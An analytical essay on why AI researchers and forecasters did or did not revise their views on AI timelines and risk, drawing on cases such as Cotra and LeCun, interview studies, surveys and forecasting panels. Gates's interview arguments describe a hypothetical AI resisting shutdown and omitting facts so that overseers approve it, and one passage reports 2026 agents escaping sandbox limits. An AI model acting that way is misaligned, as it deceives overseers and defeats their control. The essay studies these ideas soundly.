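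Hofstadter still criticized the models. In another 2023 article, quoted in The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the nature of truth* (2023), he called it a deep mistake to treat systems that know the world only through text as reliable authorities. The two positions are compatible, since a machine can be unreliable now and more intelligent than people later. But someone classifying his views from only one of his statements that year could have put him on either side, depending on the statement.

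Hofstadter worked for a university throughout and said the subject depressed him, so employer incentives are a poor explanation for his change of position. Social influence is harder to rule out. Hofstadter mentioned an interview in which Hinton said that part of him regretted his life's work. Bengio credits a talk Hinton gave in May 2023 for the argument about digital hardware, though Bengio had already signed the open letter calling for a pause. The three reversals are not independent, so counting them as three separate readings of the same evidence would overstate what they show.

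### Ajeya Cotra's itemised forecasts

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) lists the considerations that moved her forecast for transformative AI, roughly in order of importance. Most public reversals come with only one or two memorable reasons. By transformative AI she means AI that affects the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Her 2020 report had used the human brain as a guide to estimate how much computation it would take to train such a system, and then estimated when someone would be able and willing to pay for it.

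| Probability of transformative AI | 2020 forecast | 2022 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2032 | 2026 |
| 15% | 2036 | 2030 |
| 50% | 2050 | 2040 |
| 60% | 2064 | 2050 |

Her probability that transformative AI would arrive by 2036 rose from 15% to 35%, which about tripled the odds (from 0.15/0.85 to 0.35/0.65). This implies that she considered what she had seen and worked out in two years about three times as likely if transformative AI arrives by 2036 as if it does not.

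Her most important change concerned what transformative AI would have to do. She had pictured a system able to do almost everything that remote workers do, especially in science. By 2022 she thought it would be enough to automate most of the work of AI research. For example, if people would need ten years to build an AI scientist, AI systems that made progress ten times faster would need one. She also decided that the first such systems would not need to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, which had been one of the requirements that most raised her model's estimate of the computing power needed.

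She also gave more weight to the possibility that something like a much larger language model would be enough. Her model includes an "effective horizon length", roughly the time a system has to act before it gets useful feedback. Her scenario with the lowest compute requirement had assumed an average of about 32 seconds, as experienced by the system, while a language model gets feedback after about one second. If nothing else changes, the shorter horizon reduces the compute needed for training by a factor of about 32.

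The remaining reasons were smaller:

- Investment in research, and help from AI itself, might speed up progress in chips and algorithms beyond past trends.
- Larger models had kept improving, which her 2020 model had given an 80% chance of continuing far enough.
- Models had done better on some benchmarks than forecasters expected.
- She had underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of 2.5 × 2.5 × 1.5, or about 9.4. At her assumed rate of improvement, a doubling every two and a half years, that is worth about eight years of falling prices.

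Of the cases here, Cotra's change of view owes the most to argument and discussion and the least to direct exposure to new models. Only two of her seven reasons are about what new models could do, and neither is near the top of the list. She writes that she had not closely followed particular advances. She thanks colleagues by name for three of the four most important reasons, including the researcher Carl Shulman each time. She changed her forecast months before ChatGPT came out, when the average forecast in the AI Impacts survey had barely moved since 2016.

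She also acknowledged pressures on her judgement in both directions. A large revision would make her earlier forecast look unreasonable, which gave her a reason to change it too little. But most of her friends and colleagues believed in short timelines, which helped to justify their decision to devote their careers to AI risk. For two years she had constantly heard that her timelines were too long and hardly ever that they were too short, although she thought most economists and machine learning researchers would have said they were too short. She could not tell how much these pressures had affected her numbers, which she described as volatile. Even in 2020 she would have given noticeably different ones on different days.

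Cotra's list does not include a large error in her 2020 model that became clear later. The model assumed that better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year, but the real figure was about 200%, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors*. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other. Readers of the 2022 update asked about the assumption in the comments and pointed to research in which the computation needed for one image-recognition task fell 44-fold in seven years, or by half every 16 months. The update moved her forecast in the right direction, but mostly for other reasons.

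### Yann LeCun before and after Meta

LeCun is the closest match to Hinton and Bengio. Besides sharing their prize, he spent a postdoctoral year with Hinton in Toronto before joining Bell Labs in 1988, according to a profile in Fortune (2025). In 2023 he was chief AI scientist at Meta, which was building its own language models, so he had access to the technology. When Hinton announced his fears that May, LeCun predicted "a new renaissance for humanity" and said he completely disagreed that machines would dominate people, according to AI Business' *A Giant in AI Leaves Google, Fearing a Coming Dystopia*.

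A wish to please his employer, Meta, could explain LeCun's confidence about safety. It is a much weaker explanation for his public scepticism of large language models (LLMs), on which Meta was spending heavily. In 2025, while still at the company, he said on a podcast that "we are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs" (Fortune, 2025).

LeCun's departure from Meta at the end of 2025 is a partial test of whether his position there had kept him from expressing concern about AI risk. He was willing to embarrass the company, admitting in an interview described in The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* that the published test results for its Llama 4 model were misleading. But he did not sound more worried about AI risk after leaving. In October 2026 he had "zero concerns" about human extinction, according to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero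 concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026).

The test is only partial because LeCun exchanged one interest for another. His new company, AMI Labs, builds systems that learn to predict the effects of their actions in the physical world. Brown University (2026) reports that the company had raised over $1 billion by April 2026, and that LeCun said in a talk that the idea that language models will reach human-level intelligence is "complete BS". His company is worth more if investors agree. But he held this opinion before he had a stake in the company, so the stake cannot be its source.

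In 2026, AI agents repeatedly acted outside the limits people had set for them. Some researchers took this as a sign that such systems are hard to control. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, LeCun instead blamed leaks in the sandboxes, the restricted computer environments meant to contain the agents. In LeCun's view, the incidents showed poor engineering and revealed little about future machines.

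In Seoul that October, LeCun said that current AI only replays knowledge people have already gathered, but he conceded an exception for mathematics and software development (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). That exception is large because, by Cotra's 2022 reasoning, AI that could automate most of the programming and engineering in AI research might be enough to set off very rapid progress everywhere else. LeCun rejected that conclusion and expects AI to advance gradually in many separate fields.

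### Other researchers who held their position or moved the other way

Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning and emeritus professor at Berkeley, also did not change his position. He had objected to the term "artificial intelligence" in 2019, and in October 2026 he told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that superintelligence is a science-fiction term. Jordan, who now works at a French public research institute, thinks young and inexperienced staff at companies around San Francisco pick up the fear from one another, and that those who resign in protest gain attention. Cotra's remarks about her own friends lend this some support. But it does not describe Hinton, Bengio and Hofstadter well, since they were senior scientists in Toronto, Montreal and Indiana.

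In 2019 François Chollet, who worked at Google until late 2024, published ARC, a test of what he thought language models lacked. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a rule has changed them, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every rule is new, so memorised answers help little. GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, scored about 5%. That December OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, scored 76% within the contest's spending limit and 88% with far more computing power. Chollet called this a surprising and important advance and wrote that people would have to update their intuitions about AI. He added that o3 was not AGI, since it still failed some very easy puzzles. The case is stronger evidence than most because Chollet had committed himself to a standard five years before a model met it.

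New models can also lengthen timelines. After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, reviewed the year's evidence in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). The length of the tasks that models could complete had been doubling about every 170 days. At that rate, models would take another four years to complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability, the point at which AI research might start to speed up substantially. Four years allow about 8.6 doublings, a roughly 390-fold increase, so the calculation starts from tasks of less than half an hour, counting a month as 167 working hours. The researcher, who already took rapid progress seriously, concluded that timelines of under three years had become less likely, because GPT-5 had improved less than the fastest scenarios required.

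### Why the same models moved some people and not others

LeCun did not change his position, although he had as much access to language models as Hinton and more than Bengio or Hofstadter, so direct exposure was not enough to change a well-informed person's mind. Cotra's revision suggests that exposure was not always necessary either.

Researchers can see the same model, reason correctly, and still reach different conclusions because they began with different assumptions. Suppose two researchers each see a 10% chance of human-level AI within twenty years, and then a fluent chatbot appears. One thinks such a chatbot is ten times as likely to appear now if human-level AI is that close as if it is not, so the odds rise from 1/9 to 10/9 and the probability to 53%. The other thinks fluent text is weak evidence of intelligence and that the chatbot is only 1.2 times as likely, so that researcher's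 probability rises to 12%.

The researchers who changed their position had each seen a model do something that conflicted with their own theory. Bengio thought deliberate reasoning required new ingredients, but GPT-4 improved at it apparently without them. Hofstadter believed deep thinking required loops, and Hinton believed better machines would have to be more like brains. LeCun thinks the models lack the ability to predict the physical consequences of actions, so their success at writing or programming does not contradict his theory. Hinton told Digital Watch's audience that his main difference with LeCun was that he thought the models were already intelligent, while LeCun thought a cat was more intelligent.

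This pattern may be less clear than it looks, because Bengio, Hofstadter and Hinton described what had surprised them only after they had changed their minds. It would be more convincing if sceptics said beforehand which result would change theirs, as Chollet nearly did. LeCun has at least made a testable claim, saying in Seoul that robots will need a completely new kind of AI to perform actions they have not been trained for. If a robot running on a language model did this reliably in unfamiliar places, it would be evidence against his theory, and his response would be more informative than further comments from him about chatbots.

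## 2022 to 2025: whether arguments and colleagues change researchers' minds

Cotra credited colleagues for some of the arguments behind her shorter timeline, and Bengio took one of his arguments from a talk by Hinton. Such accounts cannot show how often arguments and colleagues change researchers' minds in general. Between 2022 and 2025, several groups studied this more directly by presenting arguments to researchers and recording their responses, having people with opposing views debate for months, or asking members of a field to guess what their colleagues believed.

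### Gates's interviews with 97 researchers

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. Gates found 92 of them through papers submitted to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021. The invitation offered payment and did not mention AI safety, but Gates recalled that usually fewer than 5% of the conference authors replied, and that those who did tended to be sociable people who had free time, liked talking about their work or wanted the money.

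Gates first asked whether AI would ever be able to replace all current human jobs, and if so when. Three-quarters of the researchers said at some point in the conversation that it would. Gates then gave them two arguments, using an imaginary AI chief executive as an example. The first was that nobody knows how to translate what people want into a mathematical goal, so a highly intelligent system would not do exactly what its designers meant, which would be dangerous. The second was that such a system would have a reason to stop people from shutting it down, even if nobody had given it a wish to survive, because it could not reach its goals once it was off. If the AI executive needed approval from people who read only a one-page memo, it could leave out whatever would make them refuse.

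| Response | First argument (unintended goals) | Second argument (avoiding shutdown) |
|---|---|---|
| Gave some answer | 95 | 91 |
| Called the argument valid at some point | 55 | 55 |
| Called the argument invalid at some point | 58 | 51 |

The last two rows overlap. At least 18 people (55 + 58 − 95) called the first argument both valid and invalid in the same conversation, and at least 15 did so with the second. Many of these researchers had no settled view for Gates to change.

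Interviewees repeatedly raised the same objections. Some expected developers to solve the problem of unintended goals in their ordinary work, or to catch it in testing. Others pointed out that people also fail to do exactly what others want of them, or said that perfect obedience was unnecessary. To the second argument, interviewees usually replied that designers would not choose a goal with this effect and that people or other AI systems would be watching. Seventeen people considered misuse a bigger problem. Most of these objections are predictions about what developers will do, so evidence about how companies test and supervise their systems should be more relevant to them than further argument.

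### What lasted after the interviews

Gates asked 58 of the researchers whether they had changed their mind about anything during the interview. Twenty-four (41%) said yes, 22 said no and 12 gave an ambiguous answer. But Gates tended not to ask people who seemed unlikely to have changed their minds. If none of the other 39 researchers had, the share who changed their minds would be 25%.

At the end of July, Gates emailed 86 of the participants and 82 replied. Forty-two (51%) said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it had led them to do something new in their work. This would be strong evidence that arguments matter if it meant that an hour's conversation had made half the respondents more worried.

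However, the question did not specify which beliefs had changed or in which direction. A lasting effect was less common among the 47 respondents who had called the first argument valid, 21 of whom (45%) reported one, than among the other 35, of whom 21 (60%) did. Some of those 21 may have accepted the argument later, but others may have left with a clearer idea of why they disagreed. Thirteen people had told Gates that they might be interested in alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, but none of them later reported doing anything new at work.

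Gates had also presented the arguments, helped to classify the answers and sent the follow-up email. People who enjoyed a paid conversation might well say yes to the interviewer out of politeness. Gates was not neutral either, since the takeaways in *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* are mostly for people who want to bring researchers into the field. Gates reports there that people who said they had changed their mind during the interview were much more likely to report a lasting effect five months later (a rank correlation of 0.49 among 50 people), and takes this as a sign that the answers are meaningful. Politeness could produce the same correlation, because an agreeable person is likely to say yes both times.

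The interviews also lacked a comparison group. Gates could have talked to a random half of the participants about another aspect of AI for an hour, and had someone else ask everyone for the same probabilities before and after. The difference between the two halves would have measured the effect of the arguments.

Later outreach has the same weakness. Arkose, a non-profit that Gates founded, held calls with 311 experienced machine learning professionals between December 2023 and June 2025. It reports that 78% said their first call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. In a funding appeal, Arkose says that 52% filled in the feedback form and that 79% of those respondents reported this effect. If the calls did nothing for the people who didn't reply, the true share is about 41%. People who accept a call from a safety organisation are also likely to have some interest in the subject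 already.

### Whether familiarity causes concern

If arguments about AI risk are persuasive, researchers who know them should be more concerned than those who do not. To examine this for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people with machine learning experience, most of them NeurIPS authors, and received 111 responses. Two-thirds of those who gave their occupation were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. Field based nine statements on objections raised in 42 of Gates's interviews and asked respondents how much they agreed with each.

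Respondents' beliefs fell into two loose clusters. People who thought future AIs would be tools without their own goals also tended to think we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly and that catastrophic risks are overstated. Others expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. The clusters overlapped. Of all respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both.

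Many respondents did not know the vocabulary of AI safety. Sixty-three percent had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term describes Gates's second argument, that intelligent agents with different final goals tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. People who knew the term better were less inclined to call the risks overstated (a correlation of −0.23). "Scalable oversight" is the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Among respondents familiar with it, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

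A correlation of −0.23 is small, as familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. It could also come largely from the safety researchers, who know the terms through their work and presumably chose that work because they were already concerned. Field recruited most of them through the fellowship programme that funded the survey. The table gives average agreement on a scale from 1 to 5.

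| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

Suppose the safety researchers rated their familiarity with instrumental convergence two points higher than everyone else did, and the standard deviation of all the ratings was 1.3. This two-point gap would produce a correlation of about −0.19, even if familiarity had no effect on anyone else's views.

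The last row also fits poorly with Field's explanation. Instrumental convergence is the main theoretical reason to expect self-preservation drives. Seventy percent of the academics had at most heard the term, but on average the academics and the safety researchers agreed to a similar degree that such drives will emerge. The groups disagreed much more about whether people could control such systems.

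About 56 of the researchers Gates interviewed had not heard of AI alignment, and 30 of them, or roughly 54%, called the first argument valid when Gates explained it. Among those who had heard of alignment, the share was about 62%. The small difference suggests that unfamiliarity was not what kept researchers from accepting the argument. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, too, people who had given the subject little thought had the same median estimate of extinction risk as respondents overall.

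The best test of cause and effect was an experiment within Field's survey, which randomly assigned each respondent one of four short texts. Three warned about advanced technology: a piece by Stuart Russell, an older essay by Bill Joy and part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. The fourth, a magazine article about preventing misuse of AI, did not mention AGI or extinction. Respondents rated their agreement with the nine statements before and after reading. Concern rose slightly, but too little to rule out chance, and readers of very different texts responded similarly.

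Only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 per text. With groups that small, the experiment could reliably detect only a large difference between texts, probably between half a point and a full point on the five-point scale. The reading also took less than five minutes. The experiment therefore rules out a dramatic effect of one short text, but not a modest one, or an effect of months of reading.

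Who wrote the text may also matter. Gates and Burns found in *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* that machine learning researchers preferred an essay series by Jacob Steinhardt, who works in their field, and tended not to like pieces by Cotra and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Researchers may trust their colleagues more, or they may prefer technical writing. Giving two groups the same text under different authors' names would separate these explanations.

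The evidence fits the idea that concerned people read more at least as well as the idea that reading makes people concerned, and both may be true. Familiarity with the arguments does not guarantee agreement, as LeCun has debated them in public for years without accepting them.

### Four months of debate

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which gave participants far more time to reconsider their views than a conversation or a short text does. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, who had forecast accurately in earlier tournaments, and the rest were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They went through four stages of forecasting and discussion. The organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and explanations that helped others forecast more accurately, so participants had a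 reason to share their best arguments.

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that the experts thought existential catastrophes were more likely than the superforecasters did, and that the groups differed most over long-run threats from AI. After four months, neither group had materially changed the other's views.

Rewards for accuracy probably had little influence on the long-run forecasts, since nobody can check a forecast about 2100 for decades. Participants who wanted to be right about the next three years had to take the other side's evidence seriously, but they faced no penalty for keeping their views about the end of the century. Many of the experts were also not AI researchers. Anyone who joined a tournament on existential risk had probably heard the main arguments before, and people tend to change their minds less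 when they hear an argument again.

ChatGPT came out a month after the tournament ended, and conference authors then gave much shorter timelines. But their median estimate of danger did not change, so it moved no more than the tournament participants' estimates had during four months of argument.

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, so each side could use its record as a new argument. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both groups had underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to what happened.

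| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts gave each outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. All four outcomes depend on the same improvement in language models, so they are not independent successes. The superforecasters were closer on two other technologies. For 2024, the experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and the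 superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Experts may simply expect faster change in the technologies they study, which happened to be right for AI and wrong for these two.

Across all 38 questions the groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in both did no better than two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other assuming that the current trend would continue. Short-run accuracy also had no detectable relation to a person's estimates of long-run risk. Neither the worried experts nor the sceptical superforecasters could therefore use their overall record to persuade the other group.

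### Asking what evidence would change a forecast

When arguments don't settle a disagreement, the participants may still be able to identify what would. In March 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute published results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk, in which people who disagreed worked together to find the source of their disagreement. In 2025 the institute worked on the same problem in a pilot with METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do. They asked 8 people experienced in forecasting AI and 10 superforecasters how likely certain events were, and then how likely those events would be if AI models achieved particular results.

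The main question was about a threefold acceleration of AI progress. METR measured progress by "effective compute", which combines gains from more computing power and better algorithms. If a new model uses twice the computing power, and its algorithms need only half as much for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. The acceleration would count as having happened if, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute grew by as large a factor as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. This is a demanding condition, because tripling the pace means cubing the yearly growth factor. If effective compute had been growing tenfold a year, the new rate would have to be a thousandfold a year.

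| Threefold acceleration before 2029 | Experts (median) | Superforecasters (median) |
|---|---|---|
| With no condition | 20% | 8% |
| If AI does better than human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |

Assuming the condition is met narrows the gap from 12 percentage points to 2.5, almost entirely because the superforecasters' median rises from 8% to 18%. A single forecaster who gave those two probabilities could put the chance of the condition being met at no more than 44% (0.08/0.18), because a higher chance would push the overall probability above 8%. The experts apparently would not change their forecasts much if AI did well on month-long projects. Neither group would have learned much from success at day-long research tasks, since many of them already expected AI to manage those by 2027.

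The two groups still disagreed widely about how rapid progress would affect the world. The organisers asked about four extreme events, including a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 and a doubling or halving of global energy use within a year. The superforecasters' medians were below 0.5% for every event, and the experts' were above 18%. When they assumed that progress would speed up threefold or even tenfold, both groups raised their estimates by similar proportions, which does not bring the estimates closer together. For example, doubling estimates of 0.4% and 18% to 0.8% and 36% also doubles the gap in percentage points.

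The written explanations suggest that the two groups imagined different things when they read the same condition, which may be one reason its coming true would not persuade them. The experts mostly took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived. The superforecasters were divided on this and expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent extreme effects.

There were 18 participants, and their answers to some questions differed by several orders of magnitude, so the medians could easily change in a larger sample. Participants were also predicting how they would react to hypothetical evidence, and people may misjudge how they will react to real evidence, as Hofstadter did with chess programs.

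### What researchers think their colleagues believe

Colleagues can influence a researcher without offering any argument, because people may adopt or hide a view depending on how common they think it is. For *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers can handle human language. In May and June 2022, they asked researchers whether they agreed with a series of statements and what share of the field they thought would agree. The results cover 327 people who had published at least two papers at the field's main conferences in the previous three years, about 5% of everyone who qualified.

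| Statement | Average guess | Actual agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing methods could solve practically any important problem in NLP | 47% | 17% |
| The field should give more priority to insights from other sciences | 53% | 82% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmark scores | 65% | 88% |
| Better data and accuracy could solve the main ethical problems of current systems | 47% | 25% |
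| Most recent research on explainable models is on the wrong track | 36% | 50% |
| A model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense | 49% | 51% |

The largest gap between guesses and actual views was about scaling, which later became central to the dispute about timelines. Five in six respondents thought larger versions of existing methods would not be enough. Guesses of that share varied widely but averaged close to half.

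The answer format may explain some of this gap. Respondents chose one of five ranges, from 0–20% to 80–100%, and Michael and colleagues averaged the midpoints. People with no idea would tend to choose the middle range or spread themselves across all five, and either way their average would be about 50%. That would be close to the true figure where the field was divided and far from it where the field was nearly unanimous, which is roughly the pattern in the table.

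Ignorance does not explain all of these errors, though. Exactly half the respondents thought that solving some important problems would require explicit representations of linguistic structure, such as grammar, but the average guess of that share was at least 12 points lower. Guesses about explainable models were also too low, and the true figure there was also 50%. Only 11% of respondents chose the correct range for the statement about other sciences, when choosing at random would have given 20%. The guesses about scaling and linguistic structure both overestimated the popularity of the view that bigger models are enough.

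Michael and colleagues suggest that researchers learn about their field from sources, such as social media and talks, that over-represent prominent voices and people like themselves. This could explain the respondents' error if each supporter of scaling were 4.3 times as likely to be heard as each opponent. Supporters would then be 17% of the field but 47% of the voices a listener hears (0.17 × 4.3 is 0.73, against 0.83 for the opponents). An imbalance of that size is plausible, because in 2022 the companies that trained the largest models were producing the most striking results. The error can also sustain itself, because people who believe they are in a minority may keep quiet or avoid a topic they think reviewers dislike. The respondents who were completely confident in their guesses had the largest average error.

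The sample could be misleading, since 58% of respondents worked in the United States, compared with 35% of the professional society's members, and most used Twitter. But actual support for scaling would reach the guessed 47% only if support among the 95% who did not take part were about 49%, nearly three times as high as among those who did.

Researchers guessed their colleagues' views on AGI much more accurately. Fifty-eight percent agreed that AGI should be a significant priority for the field and 57% that recent large models were significant steps towards it. They expected their colleagues to be similarly divided, so those who took AGI seriously had little reason to think they were alone. Months before ChatGPT and a year before the public letters, 36% also thought it plausible that decisions by AI systems could cause a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war. This fits the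 AI Impacts surveys, in which concern had risen by the summer of 2022 while the forecast date for HLMI had not moved.

The misjudgement about scaling is also evidence against simple conformity. If researchers had simply adopted what they took to be the common view, support for scaling should have been closer to the average guess of 47%, but it was 17%. But they answered anonymously, and they might have been less open in a grant application or a job interview.

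### Friends, field and city

In the NLP survey, 61% of respondents in the United States agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some sense, compared with 31% in Europe. Published results are unlikely to explain this gap, or the one between researchers educated in Asia and in North America. Teachers and colleagues may be responsible, but people who already hold this view may also move to the United States, where many of the companies that build language models are.

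Gates's interviews show a similar difference between branches of AI. More than half of the researchers in NLP and computer vision never called the argument about unintended goals valid, compared with 30% of those in reinforcement learning, where systems learn by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. Colleagues within each branch may have influenced one another. Reinforcement learning researchers may also have been influenced by their own experience, because badly chosen rewards often produce behaviour that nobody wanted, and they have seen this happen. Each of these groups had only 11 to 19 people, and Gates warns against trusting the comparisons between fields.

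None of the studies measured the kind of social contact that seems most likely to change minds. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on interviews with 17 AI safety experts, observes that much of what the community thinks has never been written down and spreads through "lunchtime conversations at AI labs and coworking spaces". Someone who joins those conversations every week hears the arguments from people they like and whose respect they want. Cotra had described this kind of social pressure among her own friends. The tournament's participants were exposed to the other side's arguments for four months, but had no need to keep the people on that side as friends or colleagues afterwards.

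Slow influence would be almost impossible to see in studies of this length. Suppose that living among concerned people multiplies the odds a researcher gives to catastrophe by 1.2 each year. After ten years, an estimate of 1% would become nearly 6%. After four months, it would rise only to 1.06%, a change too small for a tournament to detect and perhaps for the researcher to notice.

The studies are therefore evidence against the idea that a good argument from a stranger quickly changes a researcher's estimate of danger. Gates's follow-up is the only result that suggests otherwise, and it is the one most likely to have been skewed by respondents' politeness. Where people live, whom they befriend and which field they enter could affect their beliefs much more, but they make those choices partly because of what they already believe. To separate cause from effect, researchers would need to record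 people's forecasts before and after they move to a new city or research group. The institute's monthly expert panel, launched in November 2025, could do this if it also recorded where its members live and whom they talk to about AI.

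## 2025 to mid-2026: a panel follows the same experts

Since June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed the same people about once a month for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which will continue for at least three years. For LEAP's first repeated question, 264 people gave answers nine months apart, whereas the 2019 follow-up of conference authors compared 49 people's timelines over three years.

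### How the panel works

For *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP), Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) set out to recruit people policymakers would be likely to consult, such as highly cited researchers, technical staff at AI companies and people on *TIME* magazine's lists of influential figures in AI. Of the 339 experts at launch, 76 were computer scientists, 76 worked in the AI industry, 68 were economists and 119 worked on policy. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public also take part. More than half the experts are economists or policy specialists, so LEAP's averages are not comparable with those from surveys of conference authors.

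Most people on the organisers' lists did not join. About 3.5% of the industry staff took part, compared with 11% of the policy specialists. Murphy and colleagues weighted the answers so that the panel's observable traits matched those of the people they had first aimed to recruit, and the main results did not change. But weighting cannot correct for differences in opinion between people who joined and people with the same traits who did not.

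Panelists earn more if their forecasts are accurate. The organisers use a proper scoring rule, which means people do best on average by stating what they believe. A common example is the Brier score, a penalty equal to (p − x)², where p is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely and says so expects a penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If they exaggerate to 90%, the expected penalty rises to 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25. The scoring rule therefore gives panelists a reason to set aside the view their employer would prefer, though a weak one for events decades away.

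Panelists can also compare their forecasts with everyone else's once the institute reports the results. That may help them improve, but it also means that taking part in LEAP can influence their answers, which makes it harder to explain why those answers change.

### The first repeated question

In summer 2025 and again in April and May 2026, LEAP asked how much AI will have affected society by 2040. Panelists answered by dividing 100% among the ten levels of the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their impact. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the average probabilities for the upper levels in 2026. The first row is the remainder of the 100%.

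| Level | Experts, spring 2026 | Superforecasters, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 or lower: at most a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards | 30% | 34.5% |
| 8: "technology of the century", such as electricity | 35% | 34% |
| 9: "technology of the millennium", such as agriculture | 24% | 23% |
| 10: "technology of the epoch", comparable to the rise of humans | 11% | 8.5% |

To track changes over time, the institute calculates each person's expected level, which is the average of the levels weighted by the probability the person gives each one. Someone who gives level 7 and level 8 a 50% chance each has an expected level of 7.5. The calculation treats every step on the scale as equally large, although the step from electricity to agriculture may differ in size from the step from agriculture to the rise of humans.

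| People who answered both times | Mean level, summer 2025 | Mean level, spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

A rise of 0.20 is equivalent to the average expert moving 20 percentage points from level 7 to level 8. The share of these experts who considered "technology of the century" the most likely outcome grew from 38% to 53%. Among superforecasters, the most common first choice was "technology of the decade" in 2025 (38%) and "technology of the century" in 2026 (43%).

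Experts raised their probability of the most extreme outcomes much less. On average, they gave AI a 63% chance of reaching at least level 8 in the 2025 survey and 70% in the 2026 survey. For at least level 9, the average rose from 32% to 35%. These averages cover everyone who answered each time, so some of the change may come from differences in who took part. The figures suggest that the experts' mean rose largely because they came to doubt that AI would have only a modest impact.

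The mean forecasts changed little, but some individual forecasts changed more. After nine months in which models improved quickly, 74% of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered twice stayed within one level of their first forecast, 15% raised it by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one.

The 69 people with large changes probably account for only part of the rise in the mean. If the 40 who rose had each moved up 1.5 levels, the 29 who fell had each moved down 1.5 and nobody else had moved, the mean would have risen by (40 − 29) × 1.5 / 264 = 0.06. The rest must come from small upward shifts by many people, unless the 40 moved much further than the 29. Some of the large changes are probably noise, since few people would divide 100% among ten levels the same way twice. Repeating the question after a week would have shown how much answers vary when people have learned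 nothing new.

### Why superforecasters moved more than specialists

The superforecasters' mean rose almost twice as much as the experts', but this difference could be due to chance. If 26% of people changed by more than one level and the changes follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about 0.9 levels. If 60 of the 264 people were superforecasters, the margin of error would be about ±0.12 for the experts' rise and ±0.23 for the superforecasters', so both means almost certainly rose. The difference between the two rises would be 0.19 ± 0.26, a range that includes zero. With fewer superforecasters, the range would be wider.

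If the difference is real, the most likely reason is that superforecasters had expected less from AI, so the same results should have surprised them more. They also spent a median of 90 minutes on each of the first three surveys, compared with 44 for experts. They earned their reputation in tournaments that reward revising forecasts as news arrives, and few of them have published theories of AI to defend.

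Influence from other panelists would produce the same pattern. Superforecasters could see that experts gave higher answers, and the gap between the two groups' means shrank from 0.36 to 0.17. Superforecasters who defer to experts would move toward the experts' answers even if they had never used a new model. The institute could separate the two explanations with a fairly simple experiment in which it shows the panel's earlier results to a random half of the members before they answer again.

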